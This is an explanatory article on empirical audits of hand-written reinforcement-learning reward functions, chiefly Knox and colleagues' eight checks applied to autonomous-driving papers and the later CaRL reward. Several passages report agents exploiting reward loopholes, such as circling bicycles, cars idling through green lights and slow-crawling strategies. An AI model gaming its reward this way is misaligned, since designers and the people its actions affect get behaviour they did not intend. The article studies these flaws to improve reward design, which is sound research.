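# Empirical audits of hand-written reward functions in reinforcement learning research

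## What a reward function contains and what an audit can inspect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score. The rule that produces the score is the reward function, and in most research someone writes it by hand, usually as a short piece of code. The program learns whatever behaviour the code scores highly, including behaviour the code's author did not intend.

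Textbooks mostly take the reward function as given. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) counted four paragraphs in the standard text, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, on how to design one for tasks without a ready-made measure of success. It also inspected the reward functions in nineteen papers on self-driving cars. The article belongs to a small body of work, begun between 2021 and 2024, that audits hand-written reward functions. Researchers examine rewards that others have published or programmed, or watch people write new ones, and look for recurring flaws.

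### Rewards and returns

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's state (for a car, perhaps its position, speed and the traffic around it) and takes an action, such as braking. The environment then moves to its next state, and the reward function returns a number, usually written R(s, a, s'), where s is the state, a the action and s' the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one car trip.

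Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a toy example in which a car gets +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that makes four steps of progress and then crashes has a return of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, while a car that stays parked for the same five steps has a return of 0. The drive that ends in a crash has the higher return, even though each reward looks sensible on its own.

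Many problems also use a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further ahead they lie:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the drive that ends in a crash has a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 − 0.656, or about 2.78. The crash is four steps away, so discounting reduces its penalty from 1 to about 0.656.

### Why the reward alone does not define the task

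Two researchers can use the same reward function but set different tasks, because the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step also determine which behaviour is best. Knox illustrates the effect of the discount factor, γ, with a minimal example in which an agent can repeat either of two loops from the same state, each two steps long. The first loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. Discounted to the start of the loop, one round of the first is worth 1 and one round of the second is worth 2γ, so the second loop is better once γ exceeds 0.5.

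Step length matters because discounting applies per step, not per second. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses nine tenths of its value after about 229 steps, which is 22.9 seconds with the 100-millisecond steps common in driving simulators. Knox points out that events a minute ahead then hardly count. Among the driving papers that Knox and colleagues describe in detail, γ = 0.99 occurs with steps of 33 milliseconds and with steps of two seconds, so a reward loses nine tenths of its value in under eight seconds in one paper and in more than seven minutes in another. Knox also separates the problem's discount factor from the learning algorithm's, which people often lower to keep training stable. A single reported γ may be either one.

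When an agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, adding a constant to every reward can reverse the behavior the reward function encourages. Suppose an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Its return is minus the number of steps taken, so the best policy reaches the goal as quickly as possible. If we add 2 to every reward, the differences between rewards stay the same, but each step now gives +1 and the best policy never reaches the goal. Knox notes that adding a constant is harmless only when all possible trajectories from a state have the same length. Most tasks with a goal or a crash don't meet this condition.

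*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. Some limits are part of the task. In one of the paper's test problems, a car sits behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting moves it up a place with probability 50%; overtaking does so with probability 80% but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. The car has time to wait when many steps remain but needs to overtake when few do, so an agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot learn the best policy. Other limits only divide training into convenient pieces. At these limits, the learning algorithm should bootstrap, which means adding its own estimate of what the last state is worth. The paper shows the difference on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When the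 limit was part of the task and the agent could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, in a fall that would have ended any longer run. When the algorithm bootstrapped at the limit instead, an agent trained on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps.

Even a stationary car's return can depend on the time limit. One of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues reproduce, for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 per 200-millisecond step. A stationary car loses 1 point under the original paper's 20-second limit and would lose 3 under the 60-second limit it uses for intersections with a blocked view. For reasons like this, an auditor needs the whole problem specification: the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time-step length.

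### The task metric and shaped rewards

The task metric measures success at what the designer wants, such as the share of trips that arrive without a collision, and it often differs from the training reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. For example, a cleaning robot might work in a house with three rooms that are equally worth cleaning, but be rewarded only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under that reward and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, though the second policy is twice as good by the true measure.

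They also proved that when all policies are considered, including those that act partly at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Some disagreement between a hand-written reward and the task metric is therefore close to certain, so finding one proves little. The auditor has to show that the disagreement concerns behaviour an agent could plausibly learn, and that the behaviour matters.

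Reward shaping, which gives extra reward for behaviour thought to lead to success, is a common source of disagreement. Researchers use it because an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal may wander for a very long time before it first gets there. In a classic example of shaping going wrong, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

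Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the case to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal adds 100, so the direct route has a return of 100 − 3 = 97. If a bonus of 3 is then added for each move towards the goal, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move gives −1. The agent can therefore gain 1 per round trip by moving back and forth indefinitely. Without discounting, the return from doing this eventually exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

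The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They assign each state a score Φ(s), its potential, and pay as shaping reward only the discounted change in that score:

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is then optimal without it, and the other way round. The reason lies in how the terms add up. Over an episode of three steps the shaping rewards sum to

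(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Summing the shaping rewards along a path adds and subtracts each intermediate potential once, so these potentials cancel. In Klassen's row, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, shaping still adds 3 points for a move forward but now subtracts 3 for a move back. Rocking forward and back therefore loses 2 points, as it did without shaping.

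For an episode of N steps the leftover is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential doesn't affect which actions are best, because no action can change where the episode began, but the final potential can. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows this with two endings, one that pays 100 and has a potential of 10, and another that pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state of potential 0, shaping makes them worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever γ exceeds 10/99, as practically every discount factor in use does. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. In Klassen's row, this makes the last move worth 100 − 9 = 91 and brings the direct route back to 97.

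*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the requirement that the potential Φ be zero at the end of an episode to episodes cut off by a time limit. The requirement applies there if the algorithm treats the cutoff as a true ending. An algorithm that bootstraps from the last state needs no correction if its value estimates are accurate, because shaping lowers each state's value by Φ, which cancels the potential left over at the cutoff.

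The guarantee for potential-based shaping also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) contrasts this condition with twelve families of newer methods in which the extra reward may change as the agent learns. Much shaping never had the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards generated by a language model, states that its rewards do not follow the potential-based form. It adds that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending, and that a bonus given once for a milestone avoids this accumulation but can still change which trajectory has the highest return.

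### A reward function as code

On paper a driving reward might read: metres of progress, minus 0.5 if another car is closer than two metres, minus 10 for a collision. As an illustration, the same rule in Python:

```python
memory = {}

def reset(sim):
    memory["dist"] = sim.route_length_to_goal()

def reward(sim, action):
    dist = sim.route_length_to_goal()
    r = memory["dist"] - dist        # metres gained since the last call
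    memory["dist"] = dist
    if sim.gap_to_nearest_car() < 2.0:
        r -= 0.5
    if sim.collided():
        r -= 10.0
    return r
```

The function takes the whole simulator as input, whereas the formula takes only s, a and s'. It can therefore use the exact distance to the nearest car even if the agent has only a blurred camera image and cannot tell why it is losing points. Knox and colleagues reproduce a real reward function that compares the car's speed with a target that depends on traffic lights and obstacles, using simulator information available only in training. This may be a reasonable way to train an agent, but readers cannot see it from the formula.

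The function also stores state between calls. If a program doesn't call `reset` after a trip that crashed 400 metres from its goal, and the next trip starts 900 metres from its goal, the agent loses 500 points on the first step of the new trip whatever it does. Basing rewards on changes has subtler effects too. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, subtracts twice the *change* in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk. A car that drives fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points, loses nothing more while it stays there, and gets the 2 points back when it leaves.

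Finally, the agent may not receive the number that `reward` returns. Programmers often put wrappers around an environment, layers of code that alter what passes between it and the agent. One common wrapper repeats each action for several simulator steps and adds up the rewards; another clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the car gains a metre in each of three steps and crashes in the fourth, for rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −10. The same reward function can then give the agent different totals, depending on the order of the wrappers. If the program adds before clipping, the sum of −7 is clipped to −1. If it clips before adding, the agent receives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, a positive total despite the crash.

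A restricted specification language is a small language for stating tasks or rewards that omits some features of a general programming language, such as stored variables or free access to the simulator. These restrictions make it possible for tools to check specifications written in it, for example before training begins.

### The evidence an audit can use

The published formula is the easiest thing for an auditor to obtain. With a few assumptions about speed and distance, the auditor can use it to calculate and compare the returns of imagined trips, as a sanity check that needs no training run. But published formulas can be incomplete, and copying can introduce errors. Knox's slides reprint the CARLA reward with a weight on collision damage ten times smaller than in the 2023 article. The last term, which penalises overlap with the other lane in the article, has no minus sign on the slide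 and repeats the definition of the sidewalk term. Read literally, the two terms cancel, so the reward on the slide doesn't penalise overlap with either the sidewalk or the other lane.

Source code shows a reward function's units, clipping and wrapper order, provided that the released version is the one that produced the results. It seldom records why a penalty is 0.5 or how many earlier values its author tried. Knox and colleagues therefore wrote to the researchers whose papers they studied most closely, and recovered many missing details as well as accounts of how the rewards were designed. Memory is imperfect evidence, however. The CARLA paper's first author could only suspect that the discount factor had been 0.99, and another paper's first author did not know how much simulated time one step covered.

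Researchers who watch designers at work don't have to rely on the designers' memories. In a user study that Knox describes, reinforcement learning experts wrote reward functions in computer notebooks, so the researchers could examine the versions each participant tried and abandoned as well as the one submitted. But the task in such a study is a toy one, and people may not take the same care over it as over their own research.

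Bug reports and version histories come from ordinary programming work rather than from studies. A bug report documents a fault that somebody noticed, often with the repair, so a large collection can show which mistakes programmers make. It is biased towards obvious faults, because people will report a reward that crashes the program but may never notice one that trains a slightly wrong behaviour. A version history shows exactly which line changed and when, and sometimes why, so it is the best evidence that a reward people relied on for years was different from the one they use now. Neither source records flaws that nobody has found yet. To find those, an auditor has to go back to the formula or the code and do the arithmetic.

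## Eight checks applied to nineteen autonomous-driving papers

Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions in nineteen papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, dating from 2017 to 2020. They posted a first version of the audit in 2021 and published the journal article in 2023. They included every paper on the topic that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, which gave them thirteen. The other six come from respected venues that focus more narrowly on driving.

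The auditors tried to establish the complete problem specification for ten of the nineteen papers, which they called focus papers. Only one of the ten included all of it, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. The audit's appendix sets out the ten reward functions term by term in a common format and marks the details that came from correspondence. Readers can therefore redo much of the audit, and have some reason to, because several of its results depend on judgement.

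### The checks

The audit applies eight sanity checks, most of which require only hand calculation and some assumptions about speed and distance. In the table, an attribute is anything a term of the reward function measures, such as collisions or time spent driving.

| Check | What the auditor looks for | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policies stay the same | a problem |
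| 2. Mismatched preferences | Two trips that people rank one way and the returns rank the other way | a problem |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | An indifference point that accepts more risk than people would | a problem |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that the reward function encourages | a problem |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but that no term measures | a problem |
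| 6. Redundant attributes | Two or more terms that measure the same outcome | a warning |
| 7. Trial-and-error reward design | A reward adjusted until the agent trained on it behaved well | a warning |
| 8. Incomplete problem specification | A paper that omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the termination conditions or the step length | a warning |

The last three checks are only warnings because a designer can fail them and still have a good reward function. For instance, a paper may leave out its step length but have chosen it well. In a 2022 revision of the preprint, Knox and colleagues also treated missing attributes as a warning, which made the split between problems and warnings four and four. The journal version reclassified that check as a problem and added the finding that all ten focus papers fail it.

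Checks 2 and 3 gave the most alarming results. In seven of the nine focus papers that allowed the calculation, the reward function scores a drive that ends in a crash higher than staying parked. Almost all the papers failed checks 7 and 8, since all eight research groups that described their design process had used trial and error. The other four checks concern what the terms of the reward function measure.

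### Rewarding a way of driving

The shaping check is based on standard textbook advice, which Knox and colleagues condense to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The auditor first identifies reward terms that break this rule. A reward function with such terms can still pass if its designers used a shaping method with a known guarantee, such as potential-based shaping, or argue persuasively that the extra rewards do no harm.

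Thirteen of the nineteen papers clearly used shaping, two arguably did and four did not. Eight of the thirteen were focus papers. None of these eight identified which part of its reward was shaping and which part measured success, or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those, a 2018 paper on race driving by Jaritz and colleagues, discussed a drawback. Its cars did not find the best racing line, partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center".

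Knox and colleagues address the objection that any reward term can cause trouble in the wrong situation. A charge for fuel, for example, discourages acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a collision. They answer that fuel is something the owner really pays for. If the weights are right, an agent that trades fuel against safety gets the best overall result, and avoiding the collision easily outweighs the fuel. Staying in the centre of the lane has no such value of its own, so an agent that gives up something valuable to collect more of that reward makes the drive worse.

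The published results often made this kind of damage hard to see. Only three of the eight shaped focus papers reported the return their agents achieved. The others compared agents on measures other than return, so a reader who sees many collisions cannot tell whether the agent learned badly or learned the behavior that the reward function rewarded.

### Where the terms go wrong

The appendix lists at least one shaping term for each of the thirteen papers, and it is usually easy to think of a situation where the term rewards bad driving. One paper penalises having the turn signal on, so a car that changes lanes without signalling does better on that term than one that signals. Another penalises delay at a stop sign when the car has right of way, which wrongly encourages the car to go even if a pedestrian is still crossing.

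A 2019 highway paper by Huegle and colleagues subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each lane change. Knox and colleagues object that this discourages moving away from people or vehicles that behave unpredictably. For example, if passengers are standing beside a broken-down car on the shoulder, moving over a lane and back reduces the reward by 0.02. No term in the reward measures how much room the agent leaves, so passing close by has the higher return. The agent would still change lanes readily to save time, because driving 2% below the desired speed for a single two-second step also loses 0.02.

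Min and colleagues, also in 2019, penalised a lane change by 0.25 and rewarded overtaking with 0.5. If the car ahead brakes for something the agent cannot see, changing lanes and passing that car earns a net 0.25 from these two terms. Braking behind it earns nothing from them and loses some of the separate speed reward. Only the collision penalty of 10 favours caution, and the agent learns from that penalty only if it has collided often enough in such situations.

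Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) subtracted a penalty at each step in proportion to the car's distance from its planned path, reaching 0.5 at two metres. A car that moves over a metre to give a cyclist more room therefore loses 0.25 every tenth of a second, from a speed reward of at most 1. Moving over by more than two metres ends the episode with a further penalty of 1.

The size of a penalty can matter more than its purpose. CIRL, a 2018 driving system by Liang and colleagues, subtracts 100 points at every 100-millisecond step in which the car overlaps the oncoming lane. It also adds the car's speed in km/h at every step, which comes to 36 points per metre driven. If a delivery van blocks the lane, passing it at 18 km/h takes perhaps three seconds on the wrong side of the road, or 30 steps at 18 − 100 = −82 each, for a total of −2,460. Waiting behind the van scores 0. Without discounting,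 passing scores higher than waiting only if at least about 70 metres of the route remain beyond the van.

With the paper's discount factor of 0.9 per step, passing is never worthwhile. The manoeuvre loses about 785 points after discounting. Driving at 60 km/h afterwards, on a road of any length, gains about 25 points, discounted to the moment of decision. The best policy under this reward is to stay behind the van until time runs out.

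The reward published with the CARLA simulator penalises driving in the oncoming lane only when the car's overlap with that lane changes, and it treats the sidewalk the same way. A car can therefore drive a kilometre on the wrong side and lose only 2 points, the value of two metres of progress, which it regains when it returns to its own lane. Knox and colleagues count this term as unsafe shaping. However, their calculations assume that rewards are not discounted. Under that assumption, a penalty on the change in a state's score is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved does not change the best policy, apart from the effect of any penalty remaining at the end of the episode. The term therefore distorts the best policy very little, and for the same reason it hardly discourages driving on the wrong side.

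CARLA's reward also adds 0.05 points for each km/h of speed the car gains and subtracts 0.05 for each km/h it loses. An episode ends as soon as the car reaches its destination, so a car that arrives at 60 km/h keeps 3 points that it would have lost by braking to a stop.

### Loopholes

An agent exploits a loophole when it earns a high return by behaving in a way the designer would reject. To confirm a suspected case, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trip that contains the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original trip has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

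The auditors found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers' reward functions. The closest was a race car that kept to the middle of the track. They suggest that trial and error had already removed the rest, since a researcher who sees a car driving in circles changes the reward before publishing. This is plausible, but the auditors looked for bad behaviour only in the published results and did not train agents on the published rewards, so the check mostly tested what researchers had noticed.

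The appendix contains enough detail to look for loopholes without a trained agent, and at least one of the focus papers seems to have a large one. In a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for keeping its distance from other vehicles, which is 7.5 points per second on a clear road. It loses points for missing the desired speed, but it chooses that speed itself, raising or lowering it by a fixed percentage at a time. A car that lowers its target and then crawls along at that speed avoids the penalty and collects the distance reward for longer.

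On the article's assumptions, a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h takes a minute and returns about 550 points, including 100 for arrival. The same trip at 11 km/h finishes just inside the six-minute limit and returns about 2,540. Discounting at the paper's rate of 0.99 narrows the gap, but the slower trip still returns more, roughly 720 points against 390. Whether an agent would find this strategy depends on how low it can set the target speed and how long training lasts. The strategy may never have appeared in the experiments, in which case designers working by trial and error would have had no reason to fix the reward.

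### Missing and redundant attributes

No agreed list exists of what a complete driving reward contains, so the auditors assumed one with eight attributes to judge what was missing. These were progress, trip duration, collisions, compliance with traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, passengers' experience of the ride, and the car's effect on everyone and everything outside it. All ten focus papers lacked at least one. The most common attributes were progress, duration and collisions, and a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections used little else.

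This is the weakest of the audit's unanimous results, because the list is so long that almost any reward written for a research task will fail. Isele's car travels about 20 metres, so a fuel term would probably add little. Even miles per disengagement, a public measure of self-driving performance that California requires companies to report, covers only two of the eight attributes by Knox and colleagues' count. The auditors call the exercise highly subjective, citing LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system by Cai and colleagues. It penalises acceleration and time, which together might count as a rough measure of fuel use. Acceleration might also stand in for passenger comfort, although it ignores jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the fear a passenger feels when the driver brakes safely but late.

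The pattern of omissions is more useful than the count. No term in the ten rewards directly measures fuel or wear, and few concern the passenger. Omitting an attribute does no damage until an agent can gain reward by sacrificing it, but a good optimiser will then do so. For example, a reward for progress with no comfort term gives an agent no reason to avoid hard acceleration and braking.

The article does not count the papers with redundant attributes. It gives only an invented example, in which one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, so damage to the car counts twice. The appendix includes possible real cases. A 2019 roundabout paper by Chen and colleagues rewards speed and also subtracts 0.1 at every step to encourage a quick arrival. Both terms favour a shorter trip, although the speed reward, at up to 5 per step, far outweighs the other. In the auditors' example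 of a crash under the CIRL reward, the car spends one second in the oncoming lane. The reward subtracts 1,000 points for the overlap with that lane and only 100 for the collision itself. The overlap penalty is presumably there because driving in the oncoming lane can lead to head-on collisions, so the reward penalises the same danger twice.

### How much depends on judgement

The auditors acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping is subjective when a paper does not discuss it. They give a joint verdict on each paper and no measure of how often independent raters would agree. Some of the verdicts are hard to reconcile. They call a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane only arguably shaping, because some US states require drivers to keep right, but they classify penalties for driving in the oncoming lane as clear shaping, even though the law forbids that too. The oncoming-lane term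 is the only example of shaping they list for the CARLA paper, so the same reasoning would make that paper's use of shaping arguable too.

The classification of LeTS-Drive is also debatable. It subtracts 0.1 whenever the car accelerates or brakes, to encourage smoothness, and the auditors count it among the four papers without shaping. The term measures an outcome if passengers value smoothness, but if they value it only up to a point, it is a hint about how to drive, and one that slightly penalizes braking for a pedestrian. Disputes like these might move two or three papers between groups, but most papers would still have shaping, and the finding that designers seldom separated hints from goals would still hold.

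The auditors say they chose the ten focus papers "arbitrarily". Eight came from the thirteen papers at leading venues and two from the other six. Eight of the ten clearly used reward shaping, compared with five of the remaining nine. The auditors did not examine those nine in the same detail because the patterns in the first ten were so consistent. That was reasonable, but the ten are not a random sample, so a result such as "all ten" describes only those papers. The auditors think a similar proportion of the other nine would fail the crash comparison, but they based this view on inspection and did not do the calculations.

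### Driving rewards since the audit

A later survey suggests that these faults persisted. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Nine of the papers they reviewed had no comfort term, and none of the rewards took economic costs such as fuel into account. Thirteen papers added their terms together, so safety had no priority over progress, and another nine used hand-tuned weights. Two papers penalised hard braking to improve comfort, which may conflict with safety in an emergency. The review includes some older work and at least two of the nineteen audited papers, so it is not a clean before-and-after comparison, but it finds much the same faults in work from 2022 and 2023.

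Abouelazm and colleagues also disagree with the audit about what a good reward looks like. They recommend a penalty for collisions and a continuous penalty for risky driving, based for example on the time left before two vehicles would collide. Knox and colleagues consider a penalty for getting close to other vehicles to be shaping. Without such a penalty, a reward that counts only collisions scores a near miss the same as careful driving. One objection is that closeness is only a sign of danger, and an agent can reduce it in unhelpful ways, such as refusing to merge. But if a near miss is bad in itself, as it surely is for a frightened passenger, the penalty belongs in the reward, with a weight that reflects the passenger's fear.

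The review found no method for validating reward functions besides the eight checks, which it considered hard to use. It expresses doubt that anyone can determine by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. It proposes automating the work, starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic scenes. The examples of the van and the crawling car suggest that hand calculation can reveal more than the review allows, but a person has to think of the scene first.

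*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) changed practice more directly. It started from Roach, a popular CARLA agent whose reward adds up terms for desired speed, position and orientation, with hand-written driving rules setting the desired values. The paper reports a loophole in this reward. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some agents learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In most training runs the agents eventually stopped doing this, but the finished agents still slowed down as they approached green lights.

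The speed term in Toromanoff and colleagues' paper, one of the audit's focus papers, also gives a full point per step whenever actual speed matches desired speed, including when both are zero. However, the episode ends if the car stands still when there is no obstacle or red light, which should make waiting at a green light unprofitable. An auditor who read only the reward formula would report a loophole that the termination conditions close.

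In place of Roach's sum, Jaeger and colleagues use a single source of reward:

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each factor p is normally 1 but falls below 1 when the car breaks a soft rule such as the speed limit, which reduces the reward for that step. A serious violation ends the episode. T is a small final penalty, equal to 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. A whole trip can earn at most 100 points, so the car cannot accumulate reward forever by waiting or driving in circles. The formula contains no rules about how to drive towards the goal, which follows the advice behind the shaping check.

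The experiments show why researchers had preferred shaping. The table gives the mean driving score and its standard deviation over five training runs. The driving score is a CARLA benchmark measure that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions. The batch size is the number of recorded steps the learning algorithm uses for each update.

| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
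|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the usual batch size, the shaped reward was clearly better than the simple one. With larger batches, agents trained on the shaped reward didn't drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car keeps its position and orientation rewards. Agents trained on the simple reward improved with larger batches, and training on 300 million steps raised their score to 64. A planner with hand-written rules reached 73, but it used information about the coming traffic scenario that the learned agent did not have. This is the kind of demonstration the audit had called for, and it is good evidence that an agent can learn from a reward without driving hints, at least given enough data.

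At least one of the audit's objections also applies to CaRL's reward. Knox and colleagues had considered rewarding the proportion of the route completed, and noticed that this treats every metre as equally valuable. (Their printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, which makes progress negative.) For example, one car service might always stop halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both complete half the route on average, so both would average 50 points under CaRL's reward, although the auditors would much prefer the service that cancels.

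CaRL's reward also fails the check that compares crashing with staying parked. A car that crashes halfway along its route but breaks no other rule receives 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a car that never moves receives none. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the final penalty small so that an agent that still often crashes does not learn to stay put. They also designed the reward to have the same best policy as the driving score, which has the same flaw. The driving score gives zero to a car that completes none of its route and more than zero to one that drives halfway and crashes, if the collision's penalty factor is above zero.

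## Calculating whether a driving reward prefers crashing to staying parked

Checks 2 and 3 of the audit, on preferences and risk tolerance, both work from the returns of a few imagined trips.

### The preference test

Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assume that any stakeholder would prefer the parked car to a certain crash, so a reward function fails if it gives the trip that ends in a crash a higher return. They sum rewards without discounting and assume that the moving car avoids needless penalties and earns about as much reward as good driving can.

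The reward that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) published in *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator, makes a short example:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the progress in metres since the last step, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage. Δs is the change in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk, and Δo is the change in how much overlaps the opposite lane. The auditors assume a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h and damage measured from 0 to 1. They also assume the car is fully in the opposite lane when it crashes.

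- Crash: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501
- Parked: 0
- Success: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

The crash scores 501 points higher than staying parked. This calculation is possible for nine of the ten focus papers. In the tenth, on highway driving, a collision appears to be impossible. Staying parked scores higher than crashing under only two of the nine rewards. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) uses one of them, and *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), which presents a system for driving through crowds of pedestrians, uses the other.

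| Paper | Route (km) | Collision penalty | Crash | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues (CARLA) | 1 | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Chen and colleagues (roundabout) | 0.125 | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Jaritz and colleagues (racing game) | 9.87 | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Liang and colleagues (CIRL) | 1 | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Min and colleagues (highway) | 1 | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,367.9 |
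| Wang and colleagues (town) | 1 | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues (town) | 1 | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Isele and colleagues (intersection) | 0.02 | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues (LeTS-Drive) | 0.04 | 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Two entries differ from the audit's appendix. The appendix lists 1,357.9 for a successful trip under Min's reward, which is exactly 10 too low, apparently because the calculation applied the collision penalty to a trip without a collision. The other entry is the LeTS-Drive crash, discussed below. Neither difference changes the ranking of the three trips.

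All seven failures occur because the car earns reward at every step but receives the collision penalty only once. In CIRL, a collision with another vehicle subtracts 100 points, which a car at 60 km/h earns back in less than 0.2 seconds. In Toromanoff's reward, the penalty equals the reward for a single step of good driving, and in Wang's it equals the reward for about seven seconds.

A successful trip has the highest return in every row, so an agent that can drive safely has reason to do so rather than crash. The failure matters when the agent cannot be sure of arriving, because under the seven rewards, setting off has a higher return than staying parked even if the agent is certain to crash halfway.

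The same calculation applies to rewards outside the audit. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets the collision penalty at 200, twenty times the figure in Chen's roundabout paper. But its reward adds the car's speed in m/s at every step, so a car driving at the desired 8 m/s offsets the penalty in about 25 steps, or about 2.5 seconds at CARLA's usual ten steps per second. Driving at that speed for any longer and then crashing scores higher than staying parked.

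### What a collision costs in CARLA

The auditors assumed a scale for collision damage. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give no range for the damage and describe the simulator's measurement as the accumulated impact from collisions. They also suggest that a "large negative reward" may explain why their agent seldom hit pedestrians, a description that does not fit a penalty of 0.00002 points.

*SECANT* (2021) uses a later CARLA reward that measures collisions as impulse in newton-seconds, which is mass times change in speed. The 2017 reward may have used the same unit. If so, a 1,500 kg car that hit a wall at 60 km/h would register 25,000 newton-seconds and lose half a point, the value of half a metre of progress. The impulse would have to be about a thousand times greater to reduce the crash return to zero. Even if the simulator's unit were a hundred times smaller, the collision would subtract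 only 50 of the 501 points. Crashing would therefore still score higher than staying parked, although the collision weight of 0.00002 may well be wrong. SECANT's own weight is five times larger, so the same impact would cancel 2.5 metres of progress.

Under CARLA's reward, an agent that crashes mainly loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the trip, because a collision ends the training episode. In the example, it loses another 500 points this way. That gives it a reason to avoid collisions while driving, but not to stay parked when it expects one.

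### The indifference point

A reward function can rank the three trips correctly and still accept far too much risk. To measure how much, Knox and colleagues imagine a choice between staying parked and a gamble that ends in a successful trip with probability p and a crash with probability 1 − p. The indifference point is the value of p at which the two options have the same return:

G_parked = p × G_success + (1 − p) × G_crash

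Splitting G_parked into p × G_parked + (1 − p) × G_parked and collecting terms gives

p / (1 − p) = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_parked)

The numerator is what a crash loses compared with staying parked, and the denominator is what a successful trip gains. Their ratio is the number of successful trips that make up for one crash. If each successful trip covers L kilometres, and the crash happens after half that distance, then

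kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × L

For the seven rewards that fail the preference test, the numerator is negative and no probability satisfies the equation.

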